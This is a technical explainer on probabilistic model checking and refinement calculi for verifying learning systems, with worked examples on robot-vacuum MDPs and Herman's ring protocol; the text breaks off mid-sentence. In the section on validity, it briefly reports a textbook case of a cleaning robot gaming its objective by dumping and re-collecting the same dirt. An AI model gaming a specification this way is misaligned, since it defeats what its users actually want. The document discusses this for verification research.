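# Probabilistic model checking and refinement calculi for verifying learning systems

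## What can be verified about a learning system

Formal methods are mathematical techniques for proving what a computer system will do. Two families of them, probabilistic model checking and refinement calculi, deal with systems that behave randomly. Probabilistic model checking computes the probability that a stated property holds in a finite model of such a system. A refinement calculus derives bounds on probabilities and expected values from the text of a program. Researchers began work on probabilistic model checking in the 1980s, mainly to prove that randomised algorithms were correct (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2025, *Probabilistic Model Checking*). They have since applied it to wireless protocols, airbags, pacemakers and satellites.

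Learning systems derive their behaviour from data as well as from rules a programmer wrote. Progress in verifying them has been limited, although they seem an obvious next target because they too behave randomly. Kwiatkowska and colleagues still list the integration of machine-learning components among the open challenges. One difficulty is the size of the systems. Another is that "verifying a learning system" can mean at least three different things, and proving one of them does little to establish the others.

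### Proof and testing

Formally verifying a system means proving that it satisfies a specification, a mathematically precise statement of what it should do. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2017) describes the usual procedure, which takes three inputs: a model of the system, a model of its environment, and the property to be checked. The output is yes or no. If the answer is no, the tool usually provides a counterexample, an execution in which the property fails. Some tools also provide a proof when the answer is yes.

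Testing is weaker, because running a system on some inputs can expose a fault but cannot rule one out unless the inputs are few enough to try them all. When behaviour is random, even exposing a fault becomes hard. Suppose a program that should simulate a fair die produces a six one time in five. A fair die could produce any of its outputs, so the error is in the distribution and no single run can reveal it, as Justin Hsu pointed out in *Verifying Randomized Algorithms* (2020), a post on the SIGPLAN blog. Rare failures are also hard to find. If a system crashes in one run out of a million, a million independent test runs will still miss the crash about 37% of the time. A tester who wants 95% confidence that the rate is below one in a million needs roughly three million runs without a failure.

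Statistical model checking lies between the two. It simulates a formal model many times and gives an estimate with a statistical guarantee of its accuracy. Kwiatkowska and colleagues note that it works particularly well when the model has no nondeterministic choices and the property covers a limited period.

### Chains, choices and random programs

The simplest of the models is the Markov chain, a set of states with fixed probabilities of moving from one to another. Snakes and ladders is an example. The state is the player's square, the die determines the probabilities, and the player makes no choices.

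A Markov decision process (MDP) adds decisions. In each state, someone or something chooses an action, which determines the probabilities of the next step. For example, a robot vacuum cleaner in a hall can take two routes to its charging dock. The short way, under the sofa, gets it to the dock with probability 0.9 and jams it with probability 0.1. If it goes the long way round, then after a minute it has reached the dock with probability 0.6, has jammed with probability 0.02, and is still in the hall with probability 0.38.

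A policy is a rule that chooses the action in each state, for instance "always go the long way". Fixing the policy leaves an ordinary Markov chain, called the induced chain. Let p be the probability that the robot ever jams under this policy. The robot can jam in the first minute, with probability 0.02, or still be in the hall after that minute, with probability 0.38, in which case its probability of jamming is again p. So p = 0.02 + 0.38p, which gives p = 0.02/0.62, or about 3.2%. Under the policy "always go under the sofa", the probability is 10%. The requirement "the robot jams with probability at most 5%" therefore holds for the long way but not for the short one. Model checkers solve such equations for very large numbers of states, and engineers can state the requirement precisely in logics such as PCTL (probabilistic computation tree logic).

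*Probabilistic Programming*, a conference paper on verifying probabilistic programs, defines them as ordinary sequential programs, in a language like C or Java, with two additions. The first is a command that draws a random value. For example, a program can roll a die until a six comes up and count the rolls. No fixed number of rolls is sure to be enough, but the program stops with probability 1, and the expected count is six. Refinement calculi reason about such expected values through functions called preexpectations. The second addition is a command that conditions on an observation. If a program rolls two dice and then observes that the total is at least ten, the probability of a double rises from 1/6 to 1/3.

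In machine learning, a neural network is a function made of many layers of simple arithmetic, with adjustable numbers called parameters. Stochastic gradient descent is the usual way to adjust them. It draws a few training examples at random, works out which small change to the parameters would reduce the error on those examples, makes that change, and repeats. Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and error, using rewards. If the vacuum cleaner had learned its route this way, its policy might well be a neural network that takes sensor readings as input and outputs a direction.

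### What a correct proof can leave out

The 3.2% is exact, but only for the hall in the model. Suppose the owner buys a rug, and the chance of jamming on the long way rises from 0.02 to 0.05 a minute while the chance of still being in the hall falls to 0.35. The probability of ever jamming is now 0.05/0.65, or 7.7%, so the robot breaks its 5% requirement even though the proof contained no mistake.

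*A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI* (Future of Life Institute, 2016) states this problem in general form, in a passage that appears almost word for word in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016). In both papers, a verification theorem about an agent has the form "if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the behaviour satisfies requirements ψ". Even with such a theorem, the agent may not do what its users want, either because the assumptions are false in the real world, as with the rug, or because the requirement is wrong. The example of a wrong requirement, taken from Russell and Norvig's textbook, also involves a robot vacuum cleaner. Asked to clean up as much dirt as possible, the robot repeatedly empties its dirt container and cleans up the same dirt. The requirement should have been about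 the cleanliness of the floor.

In the survey, the institute distinguished verification ("Did I build the system right?") from validity ("Did I build the right system?"). No proof can settle validity outright, because "beneficial" and "desirable" have no formal definition against which to check a specification. But writing a proof can force people to state the assumptions and the requirement explicitly, so that others can debate them.

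### Three objects of proof

Suppose the manufacturer wants to verify the vacuum cleaner that learned its route. The manufacturer could prove something about the mathematical learning algorithm, the code that implements it, or the policy that training produced.

The natural questions about a learning algorithm are whether its successive guesses settle down (convergence) and whether what it learned from its examples carries over to new ones (generalisation). Theorems about these properties involve probabilities because the data are a sample and because a robot that learns by trial and error has to explore by trying some actions at random. Statistical learning theory typically offers a "probably approximately correct" bound: with probability at least 1 − δ, the error of the learned rule is at most ε. The institute's 2016 survey criticised these bounds because they held mostly in settings it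 called somewhat unrealistic. These were learning from labelled examples drawn independently from one distribution, and reinforcement learning by a single agent with a simple architecture and a full view of its surroundings. The survey added that even in these settings, a meaningful guarantee needed prohibitively large samples.

The survey treats proving that a program implements its algorithm, for example a reinforcement-learning algorithm, as a standard problem in addition to all the others. A theorem about stochastic gradient descent concerns real numbers and perfectly random draws, whereas a program uses rounded numbers and a pseudo-random generator, and may contain coding errors such as a wrong sign. Hsu cites work by Joshi, Fernando and Misailovic, who found serious errors in 5 of 15 implementations of randomised hashing and sketching algorithms (sketching algorithms keep small summaries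 of large data sets). The errors were in prominent open-source projects, whose own tests had missed them. Those programs were not learning algorithms, so the same error rate can't be assumed for learning software.

Errors may be harder to detect in learning code than in other software. Aiken (2015), in *Verifying Deep Mathematical Properties of AI Systems*, observed that AI software seems to "degrade gracefully" under many kinds of implementation error. A bug in a sorting program leaves the list in the wrong order, but a bug in a training program may only make the network somewhat worse, which is hard to notice without knowing how good the network should have been. Aiken concluded that such software is nearly impossible to verify by experiment. He proposed stating its mathematical properties formally, proving that the program has them, and keeping the proofs as part of the software. The project,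 for which the Future of Life Institute recommended a grant of $100,813, was to synthesise inference algorithms along with proofs that they obey the laws of probability. Wick, Banerjee and colleagues (2020), in *Verification of ML Systems via Reparameterization*, addressed the same gap between an algorithm with a guarantee on paper and an implementation that may contain errors. They used a proof assistant, which is software that checks every step of a mathematical proof, but noted that reasoning about probability in one remains hard.

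The remaining thing to verify is the trained policy as it acts in its environment. Wheel slip and sensor errors introduce randomness, and sometimes the policy does too, since it may choose its action at random, much as a language model samples its next word. The data matter more here than the program text. In the Future of Life Institute's *The Landscape of AI Safety and Beneficence Research* (2017), Richard Mallah argued that both the algorithms and the models they learn need provably correct implementations.

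A machine-learning model can supply a system's transition probabilities rather than its policy. *Formal Verification of Markov Processes with Learned Parameters* (2025) covers Markov chains of this kind. For example, a hospital might use a model to predict, from a patient's characteristics, the chances of moving between stages of an illness, and might want to know what holds for a whole subgroup of patients. For linear models, decision trees and neural networks, questions about the probability of reaching a state, the time it takes or the total reward along the way can be written as a bilinear program, an optimisation problem in which unknowns are multiplied together.

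These three kinds of result are more independent than they look. A convergence theorem describes what happens in the limit, but training stops long before then. Flawless code can still produce a policy that drives under the sofa if the rewards favoured speed. Conversely, bugs in the training code do not invalidate a 3.2% jamming probability computed for a finished policy, because the calculation does not involve the training. This is a strong argument for checking the trained policy directly, but only while the policy stays fixed. Seshia and colleagues pointed out that when a system keeps learning in use, verification must either anticipate the changes or start again as they occur. Anticipating them requires reasoning about the learning algorithm.

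According to the 2016 agenda, software-engineering standards may be the best route to confidence in large AI systems, rather than formal proof, which may be too expensive for the leading teams when it matters. In the interim, the institute suggested research on bugs that ordinary testing misses, such as numerical errors that build up slowly or faults that depend on the state of a random number generator. Systems that modify themselves raised a problem of principle, because Gödel's incompleteness theorem implies that a sufficiently powerful formal system cannot be used in the obvious way to show that another of similar strength is reliable.

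### Why the answer is often a number

Classical verification models an unknown environment by letting it do anything within stated limits. Seshia and colleagues argued that for an autonomous car in rush-hour traffic, this produces too many spurious bug reports to be useful. If the other drivers may do anything, some sequence of their actions ends in a collision, so good and bad controllers both fail verification. Probabilities distinguish them, as the 3.2% and the 10% distinguish the vacuum cleaner's two policies, even though it can jam under either. Most verification methods at the time addressed yes-or-no questions, and Seshia and colleagues called for new engines that could handle quantitative ones at scale.

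Mangal, Nori and Orso informally hypothesized that correctness properties of neural networks need to be probabilistic to capture what people mean in practice by a correct network. This is probably too strong as a universal rule, since a hard limit on the force of a robot arm is a valid yes-or-no property. It does fit properties such as fairness. Albarghouthi, D'Antoni and colleagues (2016) used techniques for probabilistic programs to prove or disprove that a decision-making program is fair over all the inputs it may receive, which one can hardly judge from a single decision.

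Verification can compute averages as well as probabilities. Kwiatkowska and colleagues give as typical requirements that the probability of a server taking more than one second to respond is at most 0.02, and that the mean time to failure is at least 200 hours. An engineer can get a yes-or-no answer by setting a threshold, and the computed value shows how far the system is from that threshold.

### Four questions for any claim of verification

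When someone says they have verified a learning system, it helps to ask first whether the proof is about the algorithm, the code or the trained result, because headlines and abstracts are often unclear about this.

What can be verified also depends on the property being checked. "Safe" might mean that a robot never jams, that it jams with probability at most 5%, or that it jams within its first hundred moves with probability at most 5%. The last is much easier to establish than the other two.

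The assumptions deserve the most suspicion because a proof does not reveal when they fail. For a trained policy, they include the model of the environment and its figures, such as the 0.02 for the long way round, which someone had to measure or guess. For a learning algorithm, they include the independence of the data.

Finally, there is no single measure of scale. Kwiatkowska and colleagues report a study of the Bluetooth protocol that analysed models with more than 10 billion states, but the protocol's regular structure allowed a compact representation, and a trained network may not be as regular. Line counts, by contrast, understate how hard a program is to verify. Hsu finds it hard to imagine a randomised algorithm of even a hundred lines, yet the correctness proof for a few lines can be a research contribution. The effort of the proof is therefore a better measure for a program. For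 a trained network, the relevant measures are the number of parameters, the size of the input and the number of steps that the guarantee covers.

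## Probabilistic model checking, shown on a ring of processes

The vacuum cleaner's problem came down to one equation with one unknown, but real models can have millions of unknowns. A protocol that Herman published in 1990 shows how the method scales and is still small enough to solve by hand. It runs on a ring of N processes in which exactly one should hold a token, for example as permission to use a shared resource. A fault can leave several processes holding tokens, and the protocol must then get back to one token without outside help, which computer scientists call self-stabilisation.

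The protocol assumes that N and the number of tokens are both odd. At each step, all processes with a token simultaneously toss a fair coin to decide whether to keep the token or pass it to their clockwise neighbour. If a process then has two tokens, both disappear, so the number of tokens stays odd and the ring never loses its last one. With probability 1, a single token eventually remains. Working out how long this takes is much harder.

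### A ring of five

Suppose N = 5 and three processes hold tokens. All the processes follow the same rule, so only the gaps between the tokens matter. The three gaps add up to five, so they must be 1, 2, 2 or 1, 1, 3. Let x be the expected number of steps until one token is left when the gaps are 1, 2, 2, and let y be the expected number when they are 1, 1, 3.

The three coins can fall in eight equally likely ways. From 1, 2, 2, four of the eight give the same gaps again, perhaps in a different order, and two give 1, 1, 3. In the other two, the rear token of the close pair moves while the front one stays, so the two meet and vanish. One step has passed in every case, so

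x = 1 + x/2 + y/4.

From 1, 1, 3, two outcomes leave the gaps as they were, two lead to 1, 2, 2, and four leave a single token:

y = 1 + y/4 + x/4.

The first equation simplifies to x = 2 + y/2 and the second to 3y = 4 + x. Together they give x = 3.2 and y = 2.4.

The ring can also start with a token at every process. Of the 32 possible outcomes of the five coin flips, two leave all five tokens, ten leave three tokens with gaps 1, 2, 2, ten leave three with gaps 1, 1, 3, and ten leave a single token. The expected time therefore satisfies z = 1 + z/16 + 5x/16 + 5y/16, which gives about 2.93 steps. Three tokens can take longer than five, on average, to reduce to one.

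Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker (2012), in *Probabilistic Verification of Herman's Self-Stabilisation Algorithm*, analysed the same ring with PRISM, a probabilistic model checker. In their model, each process stores one bit and holds a token when its bit equals its left neighbour's. A process with a token sets its bit at random, and a process without one copies its neighbour's bit. The five bits have 32 combinations, each a state of the Markov chain. The researchers wrote out the rule for one process and created the other four by renaming its variables. PRISM builds the chain from this description, then sets up and solves the equations. For the slowest start it returned 3.199998905 steps, slightly less than 3.2 because it uses successive approximation.

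### Stating a property in PCTL

Hansson and Jonsson proposed the logic PCTL for Markov chains in 1994. It has two kinds of formula. A state formula is true or false in a given state, and a path formula is true or false of a whole run of the system.

The simplest state formulas are labels, such as "stable" for the states with exactly one token. "Not" (written ¬), "and" and "or" combine them. The characteristic operator of the logic is P, which turns a path formula into a state formula. P≥0.98 [ ψ ] is true in a state if a run that starts there satisfies ψ with probability at least 0.98, and the comparison can also be ≤, < or >. Between the brackets, the path formula can take these forms:

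- X Φ: the next state satisfies Φ.
- Φ U Ψ: some state along the run satisfies Ψ, and every state before it satisfies Φ.
- Φ U≤k Ψ: the same, with Ψ true after at most k steps.

Two common abbreviations are F Φ ("eventually Φ"), which stands for true U Φ, and G Φ ("always Φ"), which means that ¬Φ never occurs. The ring's correctness is written P≥1 [ F stable ]. Kwiatkowska and her co-authors give the example P≥0.98 [ G≤60 ¬fail ], which requires that with probability at least 0.98 no failure occurs in the first 60 steps. PRISM also has an operator R for expected totals, so R<20 [ F terminate ] can require an expected running time below 20 seconds. If the user writes =? instead of a threshold, PRISM computes the probability or expected total.

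P produces a state formula, so one P can be nested inside another. The model checker works from the inside outwards, finding the set of states in which each part of the formula is true. Take P≥0.5 [ X P≥0.5 [ X stable ] ] on the ring of five. The checker reads the innermost part, "stable", directly from the state labels. It then calculates the probability that the next state is stable, which is 1 from a stable state, 1/2 from a state with gaps (1, 1, 3), 1/4 from one with gaps (1, 2, 2), and 5/16 from the state with five tokens. The inner P formula is therefore true in the stable states and in those with gaps (1, 1, 3).

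The checker now treats that set as a new label and calculates the probability of stepping into it. From 1, 2, 2 this is 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2, and from every other state it is higher, so the whole formula is true in every state. A bounded formula such as F≤10 stable needs ten of these one-step calculations. For F without a bound, the checker first searches the chain's graph for the states from which the probability is exactly 0 or 1, then solves linear equations like those for x and y to find the rest.

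A tiny numerical error can also change the answer in this example. The probability for 1, 1, 3 is exactly at the threshold. If a solver returned 0.499999, the inner formula would become false in that state, the outer probability from 1, 2, 2 would fall from 1/2 to 1/4, and the answer for 1, 2, 2 would change from true to false.

### Adding choices

The ring model has random transitions but no choices between actions. An MDP can have both. Suppose a system starts in a state where it can choose between two actions. Action A reaches the goal with probability 0.8 and crashes with probability 0.2. Action B reaches the goal with probability 0.45, crashes with probability 0.05, and otherwise leaves the system in the starting state, where it can choose again.

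The probability of reaching the goal now depends on the policy. "Always A" gives 0.8. "Always B" gives p, where p = 0.45 + 0.5p, so p = 0.9. Trying B once and then switching to A gives 0.45 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.85, and tossing a fair coin before each action gives 0.83. No policy does worse than 0.8 or better than 0.9.

For an MDP, the model checker calculates the minimum and maximum probability over all policies, here 0.8 and 0.9. In PCTL, a P formula is true in a state of an MDP only if every policy satisfies the bound, so P≥0.75 [ F goal ] is true and P≥0.85 [ F goal ] is false. A fixed policy, such as a trained one, leaves a single probability, that of the induced chain. The policy "always B" therefore meets the 0.85 requirement, although the MDP as a whole does not.

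### When to stop iterating

With only two actions to choose between, it is easy to compare the policies one by one. But with two actions in each of a hundred states, there are 2^100 policies that always choose the same action in the same state. Model checkers usually use value iteration, which Bellman described in 1957, to avoid comparing them all.

Let V be the current estimate of the maximum probability of reaching the goal, starting from V = 0. Each round replaces V with the larger of 0.8 (the value of action A) and 0.45 + 0.5V (the value of choosing B and then, if the run continues, reaching the goal with probability V). The results are 0.8, 0.85, 0.875, 0.8875 and so on, approaching 0.9. After n rounds, V is the best probability of reaching the goal within n steps, so it never exceeds the true maximum. Taking the smaller value in each round instead gives 0.45, 0.675, 0.7875 and then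 0.8, which is the minimum probability.

The sequence for the maximum approaches its limit but never reaches it, so the program needs a stopping rule. According to *Correct Approximation of Stationary Distributions* (2023), no rule with a guarantee was known until a few years earlier, and all model checkers relied on a best-effort test. Typically they stopped when two successive values differed by less than some tolerance. That test is safe in this example because each change happens to equal the remaining distance to the limit.

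But suppose action B is much slower. It leaves the system in the same state with probability 0.999, reaches the goal with probability 0.0009 and crashes with probability 0.0001. Repeating B still succeeds with probability 0.9, since nine out of ten of its exits lead to the goal. Value iteration reaches 0.8 in the first round, using action A, and 0.0009 + 0.999 × 0.8 = 0.8001 in the second. The change is smaller than a tolerance of 0.001, so with that tolerance the program stops and returns 0.8001, which is almost 0.1 too low, an error about a hundred times the tolerance.

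Haddad and Monmege (2016), in *Interval Iteration Algorithm for MDPs and IMDPs*, pointed out that, for this reason, PRISM's test gave no guarantee. The errors can be large even in small models. Baier, Klein and colleagues, in *Ensuring the Reliability of Your Model Checker*, tried an MDP with 41 states in which the correct probability was 0.5. PRISM returned about 0.1943, and another model checker, MRMC, returned 0. They also found inaccuracies in standard benchmarks, which were not built to expose the problem.

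Haddad and Monmege's remedy, interval iteration, runs a second sequence from above. It starts from V = 1 and applies the same formula. For the original two-action MDP, the two sequences are:

| Round | From below | From above | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.95 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.85 | 0.925 | 0.075 |
| 3 | 0.875 | 0.9125 | 0.0375 |
| 4 | 0.8875 | 0.90625 | 0.01875 |

The true value always lies between the two bounds, so the program can safely stop when the gap between them is smaller than the tolerance. With the slow version of B, the bounds after two rounds are 0.8001 and 0.9998. The gap is nearly 0.2, so the calculation has to continue, and it takes about 5,300 rounds to bring the gap below 0.001.

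The upper sequence may not converge unless the model is prepared first. If we add a third action, "wait", which leaves everything as it is with certainty, its value is V itself. The largest of the three values then stays at 1 and the upper bound never falls, even though waiting does not get the system to the goal. Haddad and Monmege therefore search the graph, before iterating, for groups of states in which a policy could circle indefinitely, and merge or remove them so that both sequences converge to the same number. In this example, deleting "wait" is enough.

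Several other safe methods followed, but a correct method on paper did not guarantee correct software. Computers round the numbers they store, and *Correct Probabilistic Model Checking with Floating-Point Arithmetic* (2021) confirmed that PRISM, Storm and a third tool, mcsta, could still give wrong results when the user requested a "sound" algorithm. Kohlen, Schäffeler and colleagues (2025), in *A Formally Verified IEEE 754 Floating-Point Implementation of Interval Iteration for MDPs*, also report a subtle omission in the published pseudocode of one of these safe methods, *Sound Value Iteration* (2018). The omission showed up on only one of 78 benchmark models.

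Kohlen and colleagues used the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL to prove interval iteration correct, from the mathematics down to low-level code. They control the direction of rounding so that rounding errors cannot invalidate the bounds. Inside mcsta, their code was about as fast as existing tools. The proof covers the core calculation rather than the whole model checker, but it removes a real source of wrong answers. The reliability of older results from value iteration depends on which stopping test produced them.

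### State explosion

*Value Iteration with Guessing for Markov Chains and Markov Decision Processes* (2025) names PRISM and Storm as the two main tools for models of this kind. Both face state explosion, in which the number of states grows exponentially with the number of components. The figures for Herman's ring come from the 2012 paper and the case study on the PRISM website.

| Processes | States | Transitions | Nodes in PRISM's diagram | Expected steps from the slowest start |
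|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 | 244 | 75 | 3.2 |
| 9 | 512 | 19,684 | 273 | 12.0 |
| 15 | 32,768 | 14,348,908 | 810 | 33.3 |
| 21 | 2,097,152 | 10,460,353,204 | 1,635 | 65.3 |

Adding two processes to the ring multiplies the number of states by four and the number of transitions by about nine. At eight bytes each, the probabilities for a ring of 21 would fill about 84 gigabytes. Instead of writing them all out, PRISM stores them symbolically in a decision diagram, a graph that branches on one bit at a time and ends in a probability. Where two parts of the graph would be identical, PRISM stores only one. Because the processes all follow the same rule, much of the graph repeats, and 1,635 nodes are enough to represent more than ten billion transitions.

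A compact model can still take a long time to solve, because the expected times differ from state to state and may have no compact form. For the ring of 21, Kwiatkowska and colleagues found that time was the limit, although they regard memory as the more usual bottleneck. Properties with a probability threshold of 0 or 1 take far less computation. To check P≥1 [ F stable ], PRISM needs only the possible transitions, not their probabilities, and it built and verified a ring of 31 processes, with more than two billion states, in under a second. A reported number of states therefore means little unless the report also gives the property checked.

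The Bluetooth models of more than 10^10 states relied on the same kind of storage. Duflot and colleagues built several of them in 2006 to find out how much the results depended on the protocol version and the modelling assumptions, which an engineer cannot tell from the probability that a single model yields.

### From protocols to robots

In their 2025 survey, Kwiatkowska and colleagues sorted about 400 application papers from PRISM's bibliography by subject and date. Since the early work on randomised algorithms and protocols, the emphasis has moved from checking a finished design towards computing a good policy. Value iteration is suited to this because the actions that achieve the maximum in each state form a policy, which in the two-action example is to choose B.

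Robotics is the clearest case, partly because researchers in planning and reinforcement learning also work with MDPs. One project put mobile robots in offices and care homes, where their control software repeatedly solved MDPs as their map changed. Another used probabilistic model checking to plan how underwater vehicles should collect data from a network of sensors. In a real-world trial, the resulting policies outperformed the existing hand-designed ones.

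These applications have mostly used learning to obtain the model. Researchers have learned an MDP of professional football from match records, for instance, and then used a model checker to find where on the pitch passing or shooting is more effective. The learned model is still finite, with explicit states. A neural network that reads continuous sensor values has no such list of states, so someone has to construct one or settle for estimates from simulation. Kwiatkowska (2025), in the Amsterdam talk *Provable guarantees for data-driven policy synthesis*, described the existing probabilistic tools as "limited to state-based models" and asked whether they could be extended to neural networks.

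### A conjecture about every ring

Even for Herman's ring, which involves no learning, a model checker covers one ring size at a time. In 2005 McIver and Morgan found an exact formula for the expected time with three tokens, which is 4abc/N when the gaps between them are a, b and c. For N = 5 this gives 4 × 1 × 2 × 2/5 = 3.2 and 4 × 1 × 1 × 3/5 = 2.4, as before. The expected time is longest when the three gaps are equal, at 4N²/27, or about 0.148N². McIver and Morgan conjectured that no starting configuration has a longer expected time than this, however many tokens it has. This may seem surprising, because with more tokens more pairs have to collide.

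PRISM's results support the conjecture for every odd N from 3 to 21. In the ring of nine, the slowest start takes on average 12 steps with three tokens, 10.5 with five, 9.4 with seven and 8.9 with nine. This is stronger evidence than simulation could give, because PRISM calculated the expected time from every configuration. Numerical error could not plausibly have hidden a counterexample. At N = 21, PRISM's figure for three tokens is 0.003 below the exact value, while the slowest start with five tokens is more than two steps faster.

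The 2012 study also showed that the conjecture depends on the coin being fair. When a process with a token sets its bit to 0 with some probability other than 1/2, the slowest start does not always have three tokens. A fair coin was best for rings of up to nine processes, but in a ring of 15, choosing 0 with probability 0.26 reduces the worst expected time from 33.3 steps to 30.4.

None of this ruled out a counterexample at N = 23. Mathematicians worked on the general case by proving upper bounds of the form hN² and lowering h, from 0.936 in 2005 to about 0.64 in 2011 and 0.156 in 2014. *Bounds on Herman's algorithm* (2014) still cited PRISM's results in support of the conjecture. In *Proving the Herman-Protocol Conjecture*, Bruna, Grigore and colleagues (2015) showed that h = 4/27 is correct for every N. They assigned a number to each configuration and proved that this number falls by at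 least one per step on average until a single token is left.

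## Preexpectations and refinement, shown on the same ring

A refinement calculus offers a systematic way to make arguments like that of Bruna and colleagues. It works on the text of a program without listing the program's states, so one proof can cover a ring of any size.

The calculus grew out of one that Dijkstra devised in the 1970s for ordinary programs. His method starts from a condition that should hold when the program stops and works backwards to the weakest starting condition that guarantees it. In the early 1980s Kozen replaced the true-or-false conditions with numbers to handle programs that make random choices. His version had no free choices, which are choices without a stated probability. McIver and Morgan, in *Abstraction, Refinement and Proof for Probabilistic Systems*, combined random and free choices in a small language called pGCL, the probabilistic guarded command language.

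### Working backwards through a program

In this calculus, an expectation is a function f that gives each program state a non-negative number. Hark, Kaminski and colleagues (2020) point out in *Aiming Low Is Harder* that the name is a little misleading because f is not itself an expected value. It is easier to think of f as a payoff that depends on the state in which the program stops. The weakest preexpectation wp(C, f) gives the average payoff that program C guarantees from each starting state.

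Let [B] be the function that equals 1 where a condition B is true and 0 elsewhere. The average payoff for [B] is simply the probability that B holds at the end, so the calculus covers probabilities as well. It has one rule for each construct of the language:

| Construct | What it does | Its wp for the payoff f |
|---|---|---|
| skip | nothing | f |
| x := E | gives x the value of E | f with E in place of x |
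| C; D | runs C, then D | wp(C, wp(D, f)) |
| C [p] D | runs C with probability p, otherwise D | p · wp(C, f) + (1 − p) · wp(D, f) |
| C ⊓ D | runs C or D, a free choice | the smaller of wp(C, f) and wp(D, f) |
| if B then C else D | runs C if B is true, otherwise D | [B] · wp(C, f) + [not B] · wp(D, f) |
| while B do C | repeats C as long as B is true | the least X for which X = [B] · wp(C, X) + [not B] · f |

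The following program tracks two neighbouring tokens in Herman's ring for one step. The gap between them is g, and the number of tokens in the ring is n, initially 3. Line 1 is the coin toss for the token in front, line 2 is the coin toss for the token behind, and line 3 removes both tokens if they have met.

1. g := g + 1 [1/2] skip
2. g := g − 1 [1/2] skip
3. if g = 0 then n := 1 else skip

To find the probability that one token is left, we start with the payoff [n = 1] and work backward from the last line. Since n is still 3 when line 3 begins, the program can end with n = 1 only if g = 0, so the payoff before line 3 is [g = 0]. Line 2 subtracts 1 from g half the time, which gives ½[g = 1] + ½[g = 0]. Line 1 adds 1 to g half the time, which gives ½(½[g = 0] + ½[g = −1]) + ½(½[g = 1] + ½[g = 0]). The gap is at least 1 at the start, so the terms for g = 0 and g = −1 are zero, leaving ¼[g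 = 1]. Adjacent tokens therefore meet with probability 1/4 and others cannot meet in one step, which agrees with the earlier count for the gaps 1, 2, 2.

The formula between lines 1 and 2, ½[g = 1] + ½[g = 0], equals 1/2 in some states and 0 in others. No true-or-false condition could replace it, so the calculus passes numbers backwards even when the question is about a single event.

The calculation takes the minimum over free choices, so the result holds however those choices are made. McIver and Morgan illustrate this with the Monty Hall game. Someone hides a prize behind one of three curtains, and a contestant picks a curtain at random. The host then opens a different curtain that does not hide the prize, and the contestant may switch to the remaining one. The hiding place and the host's curtain are free choices. Working backwards shows that a contestant who switches wins exactly when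 the first pick was wrong. Averaging over the random pick gives a 2/3 chance of winning for every hiding place, so the minimum is also 2/3, with no assumption about how the prize was hidden.

The order of free and random choices matters. Suppose a program freely sets x to 0 or 1 and then sets y by tossing a fair coin. Then x and y are equal with probability 1/2, whatever x is. If the coin sets x first and the program then freely chooses y, the guaranteed probability that they are equal is 0, because a free choice may depend on everything that has already happened. Similarly, a policy's choice in an MDP can depend on the current state but not on the next coin toss.

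### Refinement

Program D refines program C if wp(C, f) ≤ wp(D, f) in every state and for every payoff f, which means D guarantees at least as much as C. C is often a specification, which pGCL can express as a program with free choices.

For instance, "succeeds with probability at least 0.8" becomes a program that succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise chooses freely between success and failure. Let s be the payoff for success and r the payoff for failure. The specification guarantees an expected payoff of 0.8s + 0.2 · min(s, r). A program that succeeds with probability 0.9 gives 0.9s + 0.1r, which equals 0.8s + 0.2 · (s + r)/2. The average of s and r is never below their minimum, so the program refines the specification for all values of s and r.

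The free choice in the specification is essential. Suppose the specification instead required success with probability exactly 0.8. With a payoff of 1 for failure and 0 for success, its expected payoff would be 0.2, but that of the program that succeeds 90% of the time is only 0.1. The program would therefore not be a refinement, although most people would consider it better.

Free choice can also represent probabilities that nobody knows exactly. No physical coin is perfectly fair, so McIver and Morgan specify one as a free choice between a coin that lands heads with probability 0.49 and one that does so with probability 0.51. Any coin whose probability of heads lies between these values refines the specification. Other researchers keep the exact probability in the specification and weaken refinement instead, so that a program refines its specification "with probability 0.99". McIver and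 Morgan prefer to state the tolerance in the specification, where it is visible, and keep refinement a yes-or-no relation. This seems the more honest way to specify a learning system, since its probabilities usually come from measurements.

### Why refinement survives composition

If D refines C, replacing C with D inside a larger program cannot lower any guarantee. If another program E runs afterwards, then wp(C; E, f) = wp(C, wp(E, f)). Since wp(E, f) is itself a payoff, D guarantees at least as much as C for it. If E runs first, replacing C with D cannot lower the payoffs that E averages over, so it cannot lower the average. The same reasoning extends to conditionals and loops.

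This argument works only because the definition covers every payoff, not just the probabilities of events. Suppose C chooses freely between two options, one that always gives outcome a and one that tosses a fair coin between b and c. D tosses a fair coin between a and b. For any set of outcomes, the probability that D's outcome is in the set is at least what C guarantees, so D would count as a refinement of C if we compared only events. Let E succeed with probability 1/2 after a, never after b, and always after c. C followed by E succeeds with probability 1/2 under either option, while D followed by E succeeds with probability only 1/4. D fails the definition because the definition also covers the payoffs 1/2, 0 and 1 for a, b and c.

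Composition allows stepwise development, where a designer proves a property of one part and then uses only that property in the rest of the proof. McIver and Morgan, in *Abstraction and refinement in probabilistic systems*, demonstrate this on a program that uses fair coin tosses to choose uniformly among N alternatives. With N = 6, it simulates a die. An inner loop tosses three coins to produce a number from 0 to 7, and an outer loop repeats this until the number is below 6.

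The first step is to prove that the inner loop produces each of its numbers with probability at least 1/8. The proof of the outer loop uses only this fact and not the inner loop's code, so any other code that gives each number with probability 1/8 could replace the inner loop without affecting that proof. Let q be the probability that the whole program ends with, say, a 4. The inner loop produces a 4 with probability 1/8, and with probability 2/8 it produces a 6 or a 7 and the program starts again. So q = 1/8 + q/4, which gives q = 1/6. The published proof treats every N at once.

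In principle, a learned component could replace the inner loop. If the system's proof relies only on the component succeeding with probability at least 0.8, engineers who retrain it need only prove that bound again. Proving the bound is the hard part, and composition does not make it easier.

### Bounding a loop

Programs without loops need only substitution and arithmetic. The preexpectation of a loop is the least solution X of an equation, and in general no procedure can compute it. Starting with X = 0 and repeatedly applying the right-hand side gives approximations that rise towards the least solution. After n rounds, X is the average payoff when every run that has not finished within the first n tests of the loop condition counts as 0. In the least solution, a run that never ends counts as 0.

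To prove an upper bound, we do not need to find this limit. It is enough to find an expectation I, called an invariant, for which

[B] · wp(C, I) + [not B] · f ≤ I.

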